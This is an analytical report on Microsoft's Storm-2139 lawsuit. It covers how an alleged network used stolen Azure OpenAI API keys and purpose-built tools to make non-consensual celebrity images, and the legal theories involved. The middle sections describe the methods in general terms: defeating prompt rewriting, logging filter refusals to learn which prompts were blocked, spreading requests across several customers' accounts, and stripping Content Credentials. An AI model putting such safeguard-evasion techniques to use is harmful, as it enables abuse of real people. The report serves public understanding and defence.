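# Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, a network accused of bypassing AI safeguards with stolen Azure keys

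## What is the Storm-2139 case?

The Storm-2139 case is a civil lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against ten unidentified people in the US federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Microsoft alleges that they used keys stolen from its customers to access the Azure OpenAI Service, a cloud service through which customers pay to use OpenAI's models, and that they bypassed its safeguards to make thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Storm-2139 is Microsoft's tracking name for the alleged network, which the company also calls FizzDogg and, in its *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the Azure Abuse Enterprise. The court let Microsoft seize a website early in the case, and Microsoft named four of the defendants in February 2025. No final judgment is public, and the legal news service Law360's page on the lawsuit, *Microsoft Corporation v.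 Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), shows no outcome. Almost everything known about the network comes from Microsoft, which is both the plaintiff and the owner of the service.

### The Digital Crimes Unit

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), a group of lawyers and investigators, is behind the suit. The DCU cannot arrest anyone, but it can sue, and it routinely does. It identifies the domains or servers a criminal operation depends on, asks a judge for control of them, and then shuts them down or redirects their traffic to its own machines.

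Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* is a running list of the company's operations against cyberthreats. Despite the title, the first civil action it lists dates from February 2010. That action targeted Waledac, a botnet (a network of infected computers controlled by one operator) that sent billions of spam messages. A year later, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit worked with the US Marshals Service and the FBI and used civil court orders to seize the servers behind Rustock, another botnet. Microsoft estimated that Rustock had sent as much as 30 to 40 percent of the world's spam.

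Many of the later entries concern people who sell criminal tools to other criminals. In November 2024, a month before the Storm-2139 suit, the DCU obtained an order to seize 240 domains from a seller of ready-made password-stealing kits. Storm-2139 fits this pattern, and Microsoft calls it an "AI-abuse-as-a-service" provider. The hijacked machines in this case belonged to Microsoft, whereas those in the botnet cases mostly belonged to the public. Storm-2139 is also the earliest entry on the list in which the use of a generative AI model was stolen.

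In the list, Microsoft notes that after the seizure in the password-kit case, an Egyptian court sent members of the group to prison in February 2026. For Storm-2139, it reports the seizure but doesn't mention any arrests or convictions.

### A key that stands for a customer

Azure is Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out computing over the internet. Through the Azure OpenAI Service, customers could use OpenAI's GPT models for text and, at the time, its DALL-E model to generate images from written descriptions. The models run on Microsoft's computers, and a customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Microsoft limited who could use the service, bound customers to rules that prohibit sexually explicit content, and filtered both prompts and outputs.

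All of this depends on Microsoft recognizing its customers, which it usually does by API key. In the complaint, Microsoft describes the key as a string of 52 randomly generated letters and numbers, which the customer's software attaches to every request. Customers can instead log in through Microsoft's identity service, but the key is the default for most Azure services.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI service typically handles a request. The server checks the credential, looks up the account it belongs to, checks what that account may do and how much of its allowance remains, and only then runs the model. It records the usage against the same account. None of these steps establishes who sent the request. Okta, a company that sells login systems, writes in *Signing in without actually signing in* that the AI service treats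 a thief who successfully replays a stolen key as "effectively logged in".

Keys are hard to guess, but a programmer can easily leak one by writing it into a piece of code and publishing the code, forgetting that the key is there. Thieves run tools that search public code for these keys. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of the sites where developers publish AI models and small applications built on them, found 3,418 different leaked secrets in 4,846 applications. These included OpenAI keys, though several other kinds of secret leaked more often. Another 138 applications recorded sensitive credentials, including OpenAI keys, in their logs of what users typed.

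Microsoft has been less certain in its complaint than in its public statements about how the Storm-2139 defendants got their keys. In its blog posts, the company described credentials "scraped" from public sources. In the complaint, it said that exactly how the defendants obtained all of the keys "is unknown", but that there appeared to be a pattern of systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. A footnote adds that at least one defendant had a history on a website that trades in breached data. Some of the keys were probably leaked, but perhaps not all of them.

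### Why anyone would buy stolen access

Running large models costs money, and when someone uses a stolen key, the key's owner pays. Microsoft alleges that the defendants knew their use would drain the balances of the customers whose keys they had stolen, and that they devised the scheme partly to avoid paying for the service themselves.

A customer whose Azure key is stolen gets the blame for its misuse as well as the bill. Under Microsoft's customer agreement, the customer is responsible for any use that breaks the terms. When Microsoft's abuse monitoring, a later check of usage for suspicious patterns, confirms a problem, the warning email also goes to the customer. Someone who wants forbidden images may value this more than the money saved, since the first trail leads to a company that is unaware of the misuse.

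*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), a report for the cloud security company Sysdig, gave the trade in stolen AI access its name in May 2024, half a year before the lawsuit. (LLM stands for large language model.) It described intruders who broke into a system through unpatched web software, took the cloud credentials they found there and tried them on AI models. Their main target was a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic, but Sysdig also recovered a script that tested credentials against ten AI services, including Azure and OpenAI.

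The researchers also found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that relays requests and answers between users and a service. A seller can use one to pool many stolen keys behind one address and charge for access without giving buyers the keys, which they might resell. Microsoft describes a proxy of the same name in its complaint. This links the two groups' methods but doesn't show that the groups were connected, because the software was open source and anyone could run it.

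Sysdig's best-known figure is that an attack of this kind could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. The sum behind it is simple. The intruder uses Claude 2 at its limit of 500,000 tokens a minute (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill), at an average of $0.016 per thousand, around the clock in four cloud regions:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

That figure is therefore a maximum, calculated from quotas and list prices, and nobody had received such a bill in the incident Sysdig described. Sysdig's follow-up that September, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, reported a tenfold increase in hijacked model requests during July 2024, the month Microsoft noticed the misuse of its service. The timing suggests a connection, but Sysdig counted only what it could observe, and it sells protection against these attacks.

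Besides its price and secrecy, unofficial access appeals to people in countries where AI companies refuse service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes a commercial "shadow market" in model access to these regional blocks and high prices. Much of that market is unauthorised resale, which does not necessarily involve theft.

The trade has grown since, although its overall size is hard to estimate from the available prices, samples and forum posts. The most useful indicator is a Google threat report, which found, according to SecurityBrief US, that underground demand for stolen accounts with AI services, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, had risen sharply and that average prices had more than doubled during 2026. Researchers at the security company Sophos saw sellers offering API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to its report *AI in the underground curiosity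 claims and concerns*. Many sellers are open about what they have, and Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes vendors who advertise their session tokens (the temporary passes that keep a user logged in) as stolen. A related business has also grown rapidly. Hou and colleagues counted 513 open-source projects that repackage the free versions of AI products for uses their makers did not permit, and 93 percent of those projects dated from 2026. These projects mostly use free allowances rather than stolen keys, but they suggest the same demand for models at someone else's expense.

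### From discovery to lawsuit

Most of the dates below come from Microsoft's complaint, but the filing date comes from Law360. A Doe defendant is someone sued under a placeholder name because the plaintiff does not yet know who they are.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Microsoft discovers that someone is using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content, and its investigation shows that the keys are stolen |
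| 26 July to at least 17 September 2024 | Period of the alleged fraud; the uses of stolen keys to which Microsoft gives dates fall before 19 August |
| 19 December 2024 | Microsoft sues ten Doe defendants under seal, so that the filings stay secret at first |
| 10 January 2025 | The filings become public, and the DCU announces the case |
| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft files an amended complaint that names four defendants |

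Law360 dates the unsealing to Friday 10 January, which is more exact than the "mid-January" given in *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

The end date of the alleged conduct is less clear than the table suggests. Microsoft alleges that use of the stolen keys would have continued past September if it had not cancelled and replaced them. It also alleges in the same document that the defendants kept communicating to further the scheme until at least January 2025, but the exact day was left as the placeholder "DATE". Microsoft had apparently dealt with the keys it knew about some three months before it went to court, but it believed the group would start again as soon as it got more.

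### What Microsoft told the public

Steven Masada, assistant general counsel at the DCU, announced the case in a blog post, *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, on the day the filings became public. He described a "foreign-based" group that had built software to exploit customers' exposed credentials, altered what the AI services would do and resold access with detailed instructions. He wrote that Microsoft had revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. A court order had also let Microsoft seize a website, which it hoped to use to learn who was behind the operation and how they made money.

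In the post, Masada did not name the Azure OpenAI Service or give the number of defendants, and described the images only with words such as "harmful" and "illicit". Someone who read only the post would not have known that the case concerned sexual images of real people.

His second post, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, came out on 27 February 2025 and filled most of these gaps. It introduced the name Storm-2139, named four people and stated that the content included non-consensual intimate images of celebrities, meaning sexual images made or shared without their consent. Masada also reported that the seizure had set members of the group against each other, and that some had published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft had traced two members of the group, previously described as foreign, to Illinois and Florida, but withheld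 their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft also withheld some details to protect the victims. It did not name the celebrities, and it kept the images and prompts out of its court filings so that they would not spread further. That seems reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check how many people the images show or how explicit they are. In the complaint, Microsoft says there were "thousands" of harmful images but gives no breakdown.

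The second post also divides the network into three tiers. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users typed the prompts and made the images.

The division is a helpful sketch of a supply chain, but Microsoft does not apply it strictly. Its post calls all four named people "primary developers" of the tools, yet the diagram in the post places three of them among the providers. In the complaint, Microsoft groups creators and providers together as "Infrastructure Provider Defendants". The users are also a mixed group. Of the seven whom Microsoft sued as Does, it accuses four of making intimate images of celebrities. The other three allegedly accessed the service without permission but do not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. Microsoft does not explain what they wanted, and the obvious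 guess is free use of an expensive model.

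## Which safeguards failed, and what did Microsoft change?

A request to make an image on the Azure OpenAI Service had to pass several layers of protection, which Microsoft describes at length in its amended complaint. Microsoft alleges that the defendants bypassed nearly all of them. But it says much more about the defendants' tools than about how well each layer worked, so the extent of each failure often has to be inferred.

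### Vetting the customer

The first layer of safeguards applied before a customer sent any request. Azure OpenAI was a "Limited Access" service, so Microsoft set the criteria for who could use it. New customers had to open an Azure account with an accurate name, location and contact details, and agree not to rent out the service or work around its technical limits. Microsoft's code of conduct also required customers to build protections into their own applications, such as strong limits on inputs and outputs and ways to detect fraudulent users.

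Vetting customers was meant to keep out people with bad intentions and to give Microsoft someone to hold responsible if a customer broke the rules. A stolen key defeats both aims. Microsoft alleges that the defendants used the accounts of companies it had already accepted, so it never vetted the people typing the prompts. The customers' own protections didn't help either, because the requests came from the defendants' software rather than the customers' applications.

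### The API key

The API key was supposed to let only paying customers run the models. Microsoft alleges that the defendants got past this check with two pieces of software. The first, de3u, ran on the user's own computer and offered a simple form for describing an image and choosing settings, so that people who couldn't write code could use it. The second was a reverse proxy between de3u and Azure. Together they produced requests that carried stolen keys and looked like those of paying customers.

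A key may not have been quite enough by itself. Microsoft says that its system delivers content made with a customer's key only to an address the customer has specified, and that the defendants' tools changed where the images went. But Microsoft does not explain how this restriction worked or how strict it was, so it is hard to judge how much the break-in depended on technical skill and how much on having the key.

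The key was the only relevant safeguard for Does 8 to 10, the three users who allegedly made nothing prohibited, because even a perfect content filter would have had nothing to catch.

Microsoft admits in paragraph 79 of the complaint that it is uncertain where all the keys came from, and it seems to have remained so. In slides for US state legislators, from 2025 or later, it still listed "Unknown origin of access", apparently in reference to this case. How the keys were obtained affects who was at fault. A customer who accidentally publishes a key has made a mistake that Microsoft warns against. But Microsoft also acknowledges in the complaint that intruders can steal keys from secure environments, for example in a data breach, and a customer whose key was stolen that way may not have been careless.

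Microsoft's own choices also played a part. Customers who accepted the default setup got a key, although Microsoft advised against using keys for live systems. In the complaint, Microsoft quotes its advice to move those systems to Entra ID, its identity service, and give each user access according to their role. It advised customers who preferred to keep using keys to monitor who had them and replace them regularly. One of the quoted warnings refers to the risk to "your search service", which suggests that Microsoft wrote it for a different Azure product. The complaint does not make clear how prominently Microsoft had warned the customers whose keys the defendants allegedly stole.

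### Rewriting the prompt

After Azure accepted a request, it could change the wording before DALL-E produced an image. Microsoft calls this prompt transformation and applied it to every DALL-E prompt by default. It was meant to make prompts safer in areas including depictions of public figures, deceptive images of political candidates and protected material. For example, it might replace a celebrity's name with a general description.

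Microsoft alleges that the defendants designed de3u "to try to prevent" this rewriting, but does not say how often it succeeded. If users did obtain intimate images of recognizable celebrities, de3u must have sometimes prevented the rewriting, or the rewriting must have been too weak to block those images.

The model itself also had some protection. According to statements on OpenAI's website that Microsoft cites, OpenAI had removed the most explicit content from DALL-E's training data and used techniques to prevent photorealistic images of real people's faces. Microsoft does not explain why these measures failed to prevent the images. The images may not have been photorealistic, or the measures may have been less effective than OpenAI hoped, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the images.

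### The content filter

The content filter is a group of classifier models that check both the prompt and the output for four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rate the severity as safe, low, medium or high. If the filter flags a prompt, the user gets an error message. If it flags the output, the service withholds some or all of it and marks the response as filtered.

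These messages are useful to honest customers, whose software must be able to identify why a request failed. Microsoft alleges that they also helped the defendants. De3u detected and reported refusals, and the reverse proxy logged the filter's results, so users could learn which prompts the service refused. Microsoft alleges that these features, along with the ability to send requests through software, let the defendants find ways around its content and abuse measures.

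The existence of such a log implies that the filter blocked at least some requests. Microsoft doesn't say how many, which makes it hard to judge how well the filter worked. A few thousand harmful images would indicate a very poor filter if users made ten thousand attempts, but a fairly good one if they made several million.

Microsoft also does not disclose which filter settings the affected customers had chosen. Customers can adjust how strictly the filter treats each category, with separate settings for prompts and outputs, although only customers Microsoft has approved get full control. These settings belong to the customer's account, as the key does, so in some cases the defendants may have faced a weaker filter than the default.

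### Abuse monitoring

The filter checks one request at a time, whereas abuse monitoring detects patterns in a customer's usage, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for this monitoring for up to 30 days, unless it has allowed the customer to opt out. When the system flags content, authorized employees may review it and confirm or correct the finding. If they confirm enough abuse, Microsoft usually gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem. Serious or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

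This procedure suits cases where a customer or its users are misusing the service, but it works badly for theft because it penalizes the victim. Suspending the account cuts off the thief, but it also stops the customer's legitimate work, and a thief with other stolen keys can carry on. Microsoft alleges that the reverse proxy routed requests to a list of different Azure endpoints. If those belonged to several customers, one user's prompts could be spread across several accounts, and a system that examines each customer's usage separately would detect only part of the pattern.

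The eligibility checks, the contract and the monitoring all attach responsibility to an account, so they work only while the account holder controls the key. Microsoft was not the only company exposed to this weakness. It alleges that one defendant adapted the proxy for Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google credentials.

It is unclear whether abuse monitoring uncovered the scheme. The dates in the complaint suggest that Microsoft noticed the misuse within about five days of the start of the alleged fraud. But that start date may only mark the earliest use Microsoft can document, since the company also alleges that the defendants devised their scheme before July.

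### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are metadata attached to an image to record which tool made it. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. They are meant to help people who come across the image later, including investigators, learn that a machine made it and which service was involved, but they can't stop anyone from making it.

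This safeguard apparently worked at first. Microsoft says images saved on the proxy's server still carried the credentials, which identified the Azure OpenAI Service. But it alleges that the defendants' system had a function for replacing the original metadata with its own. An image altered this way would no longer identify Microsoft as its source.

Microsoft does not estimate how many images lost their credentials. In its trademark claim, it alleges that the defendants made or distributed images with Microsoft's name still in the metadata. If that is right, some images must have kept their credentials.

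### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft first responded by cancelling stolen keys. In his January 2025 post, Masada wrote that the company had revoked the group's access "upon discovery". But the group allegedly kept using stolen keys for weeks afterwards, perhaps because Microsoft cancelled keys as it found them while the group moved on to others.

Both of Microsoft's posts are vague about the other changes. Masada mentioned "countermeasures" and "additional safety mitigations" without describing them. The slides for state legislators give more detail. They have no date or speaker's name, but they cite a 2025 survey and are on the website of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). NCSL held its annual summit in Boston from 4 to 6 August 2025, according to its *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025). Microsoft may well have presented the slides there, but nothing in them confirms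 it.

In the slides, Microsoft reports that it replaced 379 compromised API keys and notified the customers. It gave no indication of the theft's size in the complaint or either post. The number of customers affected may be lower, since one customer may have lost several keys. The figure also doesn't show where the keys came from. Public sources could easily have supplied that many, since *Your Space is My Zone* found thousands of leaked secrets on one type of site.

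The slides contain seven other measures:

- new protections and alerts in Microsoft Defender, the company's security software
- stronger guardrails, with no indication of which ones
- more internal tools for detecting fraud and abuse
- better "social listening", which presumably means watching what people say about such schemes online
- reports of abusive images and prompts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children
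- a new rule on API keys in Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, its internal requirements for building software
- guidance for investigators who work on AI cases

The reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States, are a significant addition to what Microsoft alleged in court. Its complaint does not allege that any image showed a child, but in the same slides it names children among the groups that the abusive images targeted, along with women, minority groups and celebrities. Microsoft does not say there how many images targeted children or how many reports were made, and it may have had good reason to leave this material out of a public lawsuit.

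Several of the measures address the weakness in the key system. Alerts and fraud detection could help Microsoft recognize a stolen key before it treats the customer as the offender. The new development rule is harder to interpret, because the slide describes it only as a requirement "around API key management discovery". It probably concerns finding keys that developers have left exposed. But the Security Development Lifecycle applies to Microsoft's own developers, so the rule would not by itself prevent a customer from publishing a key.

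Microsoft could have required identity-based login for its image models or made it the default, but its slides list neither step among the remedies. Such a change would have removed the need for a single key that gives access to whoever holds it. It would not have ended the problem, because thieves can also steal session tokens. The slides describe what customers lost as "keys & tokens", although "tokens" there might mean the units by which Microsoft bills them.

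Attackers have continued to look for such credentials. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft security report published in August 2026, described attacks on exposed AI gateways in which intruders harvested credentials. A gateway is a server that passes an organization's requests to one or more AI services. It often holds the keys for all of them, so a single break-in can expose every key.

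### How far Microsoft examined its own part

Microsoft has told the public much more about the people it is suing than about its own shortcomings. In his first post, Masada wrote that criminals find ways to bypass "even the most robust security measures". In the second, Microsoft emphasized that the misuse "required deliberate efforts to bypass our safeguards". Both statements may be true, but they explain the misuse only by what the attackers did, and neither post identifies a safeguard that failed.

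Journalists learned little more. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was continuing to work on safety systems such as content filtering and operational monitoring, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit*, and sent links to its security blogs. Another news report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, noted that Microsoft had not specified how the images violated its safety guidelines. Microsoft had named the kind of content involved, but it had not said how its filter rated that content. The rating would have shown whether the filter missed the images or was never properly applied to them.

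There are legitimate reasons for Microsoft to disclose so little. A detailed account of what got past the filter could serve as instructions for the next group. Microsoft also had a legal interest in presenting its safeguards as strong, because its copyright claims rest partly on the argument that its key system "effectively controls access" to its software. The defendants could have cited a frank list of that system's faults against this argument.

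Those reasons don't explain everything Microsoft left out. It could have disclosed whether its abuse monitoring raised the first alarm, how long a typical stolen key stayed in use, and what share of the group's prompts the filter refused. That information would help customers judge how much to rely on the safeguards and would do little to help anyone bypass them.

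## What law did Microsoft use, and what did the court order?

Microsoft makes seven claims in its amended complaint, five under federal statutes and two under Virginia's common law, which is law developed through judges' decisions. Microsoft could not prosecute the people it blamed, so it had to present their scheme as a series of wrongs against the company. Congress wrote none of the statutes with AI models in mind.

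| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | The defendants used stolen keys to enter computers reserved for authenticated customers |
| Circumventing access controls, under section 1201(a)(1) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) | They got past the key system and content filters, which protect Microsoft's copyrighted software |
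| Trafficking in circumvention tools, under section 1201(a)(2) of the DMCA | They made and supplied the technology for doing this |
| False designation of origin, under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law | They made or distributed harmful images whose metadata named Microsoft as the source |
| Racketeering, under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | They ran a joint enterprise through wire fraud and access device fraud |
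| Trespass to chattels, an old claim for meddling with someone's goods | They used and burdened Microsoft's computers without permission |
| Tortious interference with contract | They knowingly drained money that customers had paid under their contracts with Microsoft |

### What the claims require

The CFAA claim fits the alleged facts best. The CFAA is a criminal law against hacking that also lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft says it easily passed that threshold because its staff and outside lawyers spent months investigating and repairing the breach, and the stolen service was worth more than $5,000. The provision it cites also requires "damage", meaning harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Microsoft says much less about that requirement, and a defendant who came to court could challenge the claim on that ground.

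Congress passed RICO in 1970 to fight organized crime. The RICO claim is more ambitious because a plaintiff must show a pattern of specified crimes. Microsoft alleges that the defendants committed wire fraud by sending stolen keys over the internet to pass themselves off as customers. It also alleges access device fraud, which covers dealing in codes and equipment that can be used to obtain something of value.

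The main period of alleged fraud lasted less than eight weeks, which makes a pattern of crimes hard to prove. The US Supreme Court held in 1989, in *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell*, that crimes lasting a few weeks or months do not form a pattern unless they threaten to continue. This probably explains why Microsoft also alleges that the defendants had done similar things before, had targeted other AI companies and would start again if they got more keys. If Microsoft proved all this, it could collect three times its losses, plus its lawyers' fees.

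The trademark claim is odd because the label on the images was accurate: Microsoft's service did generate them. Microsoft argues that people who saw its name in the metadata might think it had sponsored or approved the images, and that this association would tarnish a famous brand. Few people inspect an image's metadata, so the confusion may have been slight. Law360 nevertheless lists the whole case under "Trademark".

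Microsoft puts a figure on its damages only for the two DMCA claims. There it can choose statutory damages, which the law sets in advance so that a plaintiff need not prove its losses. The range is $200 to $2,500 per act, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts for each claim:

2,500 × $200 = $500,000

2,500 × $2,500 = $6,250,000

A court that awarded both claims in full would therefore order between $1 million and $12.5 million, although it might decide that this compensated Microsoft twice for the same harm. Microsoft does not explain how it counted the acts, which could be images or requests sent with stolen keys. The count is harder to justify for trafficking, because the statute also lets a court count by device or product. If a judge counted only the two main programs, the trafficking award would be between $400 and $5,000.

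Microsoft probably wanted the injunctions more than money. In the list of requests that ends the complaint, it puts the injunctions first. It also asks for its actual damages and the defendants' profits, but does not repeat its earlier demands for statutory or triple damages.

### Is using a stolen key "circumvention"?

Section 1201 protects the technical locks on copyrighted works. It defines circumvention as descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a lock, without the copyright owner's authority. Microsoft alleges that the defendants presented keys it had issued and that its system accepted them, not that they cracked the key system. The dispute is over whether using a genuine key without permission counts as bypassing the lock.

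In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems, Ltd. v. Berkshire Information Systems, Inc.* (2004), a federal court in New York held that using someone else's password without permission was not circumvention under section 1201. I.M.S. ran a website for tracking magazine advertising and gave each client a password. It alleged that Berkshire, a competitor, used a client's password to get in and copied about 85 percent of its report formats. Judge Buchwald, who found no earlier ruling on the question, agreed that a password was the kind of lock section 1201 protects. But she reasoned that the lock had worked as intended and that Berkshire had bypassed only I.M.S.'s permission. She let the CFAA claims proceed, so the same conduct could still be illegal hacking.

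In 2005, a federal court in Washington, DC, held that using a username and password without permission was not circumvention, however the user had obtained them. Law Journal Newsletters' *The Dismantling of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions* (2006) describes the case, *Egilman v. Keller & Heckman*, in which a law firm and others allegedly entered a doctor's website with credentials they had no right to use. The court thus rejected a distinction Microsoft might draw between its stolen keys and Berkshire's password, which came from a client. The law blog internetcases describes a similar outcome from 2021 in *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward*. An employee who had accepted a job with a competitor had used her own login to download her employer's files.

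Courts in California have ruled the other way, once in Microsoft's favor. In *Microsoft v. EEE Business* (2008), a judge held that a person who sold a 25-character Microsoft license key without permission had circumvented the company's access control. In *Actuate Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation et al* (2010), the software company Actuate alleged that IBM had posted Actuate's license keys online. IBM relied on I.M.S. and the rulings that followed it. Magistrate Judge Spero found that the two sets of cases could not be reconciled and followed the California ones. The New York court had contrasted using a password with using a skeleton key or the combination to a safe, which would count as circumvention. Spero saw no real difference between a combination and a password.

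Spero's comparison is hard to answer, but the New York reading has the practical advantage of keeping section 1201 from turning every misuse of a password into a copyright case. The CFAA already covers break-ins. None of these rulings binds a judge in Virginia.

Microsoft has a better answer to another possible defense, that its keys did not "effectively" control access. Revision Legal's *No DMCA Violation Where Key Was Not an Effective Security Control* discusses a 2020 appeal in which a company protected a database with a USB key, but anyone could get in with a well-known default password. The court held that the USB key did not effectively control access. Azure has no such general way around its keys. A key leaked online gives access to only one customer's account.

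For the trafficking claim, Microsoft must show that the tools were primarily designed for circumvention, had little other commercial use or were marketed for circumvention. It pleads the first. This claim also has a weakness, because the reverse proxy was open-source software that could presumably carry requests made with lawfully bought keys too. But Microsoft alleges that the defendants built features to defeat the prompt rewriting and to change where images went, which would be harder to explain as conveniences for paying customers.

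### Could the theory reach people who test AI systems?

In addition to its argument about the keys, Microsoft argues that its content filters and abuse-monitoring software are copyrighted works, shaped by "artistic and safety considerations". It says the defendants used technical means to bypass the filters and so reached parts of the software they could not otherwise have accessed. This argument would help Microsoft avoid the I.M.S. ruling, because a valid key does not give anyone permission to bypass a filter.

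The argument is incomplete, however, because Microsoft does not say which parts of its code a person can reach by getting a prompt past a filter and receiving an image. The image can't easily serve as the protected work either, since US copyright law does not protect machine-made images without human authorship. The argument also does not apply to the three users who allegedly made nothing prohibited.

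The argument that beating a filter counts as circumvention could cause trouble for researchers, who routinely test AI models by trying to get forbidden output from them, often through accounts they pay for. If a court agreed, a researcher who succeeded with 1,000 prompts could in theory face statutory damages of $200,000 to $2.5 million. Nothing in the complaint suggests that Microsoft wants to sue such researchers, and a court could accept its argument about stolen keys without accepting the one about filters. But another company could use the filter argument in a less sympathetic case.

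Section 1201 has exceptions for some security research, which critics have long considered too narrow. The EFF, a digital-rights group, cites threats against Professor Edward Felten's research team and the prosecution of the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov. It says fear of liability has led programmers to remove security software from their websites. Those disputes did not involve AI, but they show that companies have used the law against researchers before.

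AI researchers had sought an exemption from section 1201. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In October 2024, two months before Microsoft sued, the Librarian followed the Office's advice and refused one for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Office recognized that the research was important, but found that the obstacles researchers described came from AI companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201.

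That reasoning is only partly reassuring. It suggests that the Office did not think section 1201 was blocking the researchers, but under Microsoft's argument about filters, it would be. Even an exemption would have covered only the act of circumvention, so a researcher who published a testing tool could still have faced a trafficking claim.

Microsoft can win without resolving the copyright questions, because its CFAA claim does not depend on them. The DMCA claims mainly let Microsoft seek statutory damages and sue toolmakers, including one named defendant whom it does not accuse of entering Azure.

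### How a Virginia court could reach people abroad

A US court normally needs a connection between the defendant and the court's location. Most of the defendants appear to live outside the United States, and Microsoft is in Washington State. Microsoft therefore based the connection on the internet infrastructure that the group allegedly used.

Public Interest Registry and Verisign, which run the .org and .net domains, are both in Reston, Virginia. Microsoft alleges that the defendants chose .org and .net addresses knowing that every visit would depend on equipment in Virginia. It also alleges that they set up their system to copy finished images to a rented Amazon server there.

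The server is the stronger connection to Virginia, because the images allegedly passed through it. Using a .org address is weak evidence of dealings with the state, because people all over the world use them. The address in this case was also a page on a public text-sharing site, so the defendants may never have thought about who ran the domain.

Microsoft's fallback is Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. For claims under federal law, the rule gives a federal court jurisdiction over a foreign defendant who has enough contact with the United States as a whole but is outside the jurisdiction of every state's courts. To show that contact, Microsoft alleges that the defendants used its servers and those of Amazon and the internet company Cloudflare, and distributed harmful material in the country. This argument looks sounder than the one about domain names, although it doesn't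 by itself cover the two Virginia claims.

The domain registries matter because they can redirect a website without the defendant's cooperation. A registry in Reston, Virginia, has to obey an American judge, even if a defendant in Iran or Vietnam ignores the order.

### What the court ordered

Microsoft reports that the court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which together let the company seize a website central to the operation. The site is probably the .net domain that Microsoft asks to control in its complaint. A temporary restraining order lasts days or weeks and can be issued before the defendants know about the case, while a preliminary injunction lasts until judgment and normally requires notifying them first. Judge Michael Nachmanoff has the case.

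In CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that traffic to the seized site would go to a "sinkhole", a server run by the DCU, where investigators could analyze it.

The court also allowed expedited discovery, so Microsoft could demand evidence from other companies at the start of the case. Plaintiffs usually have to confer with the defendants first, which is impossible when they don't know who the defendants are. Microsoft also obtained an order to preserve evidence at the places it had identified as hosting the infrastructure. Microsoft later said "investigation and discovery" had helped it identify some of the people it had sued as unnamed "Doe" defendants.

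Microsoft has used the same procedure in another case. In May 2026, according to internetcases (2026), it obtained a one-sided restraining order against people accused of selling fraudulent software certificates, then asked the court to turn it into a preliminary injunction. It again relied on RICO, the CFAA and the Lanham Act.

A judge issues this kind of order after seeing only the plaintiff's evidence, with no opponent in court to challenge it. The judge decides whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether it faces harm that money can't repair, how an order would affect each side, and whether it would serve the public. The seizure therefore doesn't establish that Microsoft's allegations are true, or that a judge would accept its reading of section 1201 after hearing the other side.

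In *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated*, law professors Lubin and Marinotti (2021) criticized Microsoft's earlier cases. They argued that courts developed temporary orders to hold things steady until a trial, but Microsoft used them to get the result it wanted and showed little interest in what came after. They also doubted that judges could assess long technical lists of servers and domains, citing as evidence the bonds of $50,000 to $250,000 that Microsoft had to post in case an order wrongly harmed someone. In 2014, one of Microsoft's operations cut off nearly five million innocent subdomains.

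Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023) replied on Microsoft's behalf in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*. They wrote that the company supports its requests with sworn statements, that judges question its witnesses and lawyers at hearings, and that it then contacts the defendants repeatedly by email and instant message so that they can come to court. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey argued that if defendants don't appear, a default judgment can properly end the case without a trial. They also blamed the 2014 outage on faulty implementation and said Microsoft had since changed its planning.

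The risk to bystanders seems much smaller in the Storm-2139 case, where Microsoft seized a single website. The criticism about temporary orders applies more strongly. Almost two years after the lawsuit began, no final judgment is public, so an order meant to last until judgment has presumably served in place of one. CSIS's *Civil Takedowns*, a commentary by Sezaneh Seymour, blames the legal system more than the companies. Seymour argues that courts are stretching rules made for commercial disputes because they have nothing better, and that a specialized court could handle these cases more predictably.

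### The people in the images

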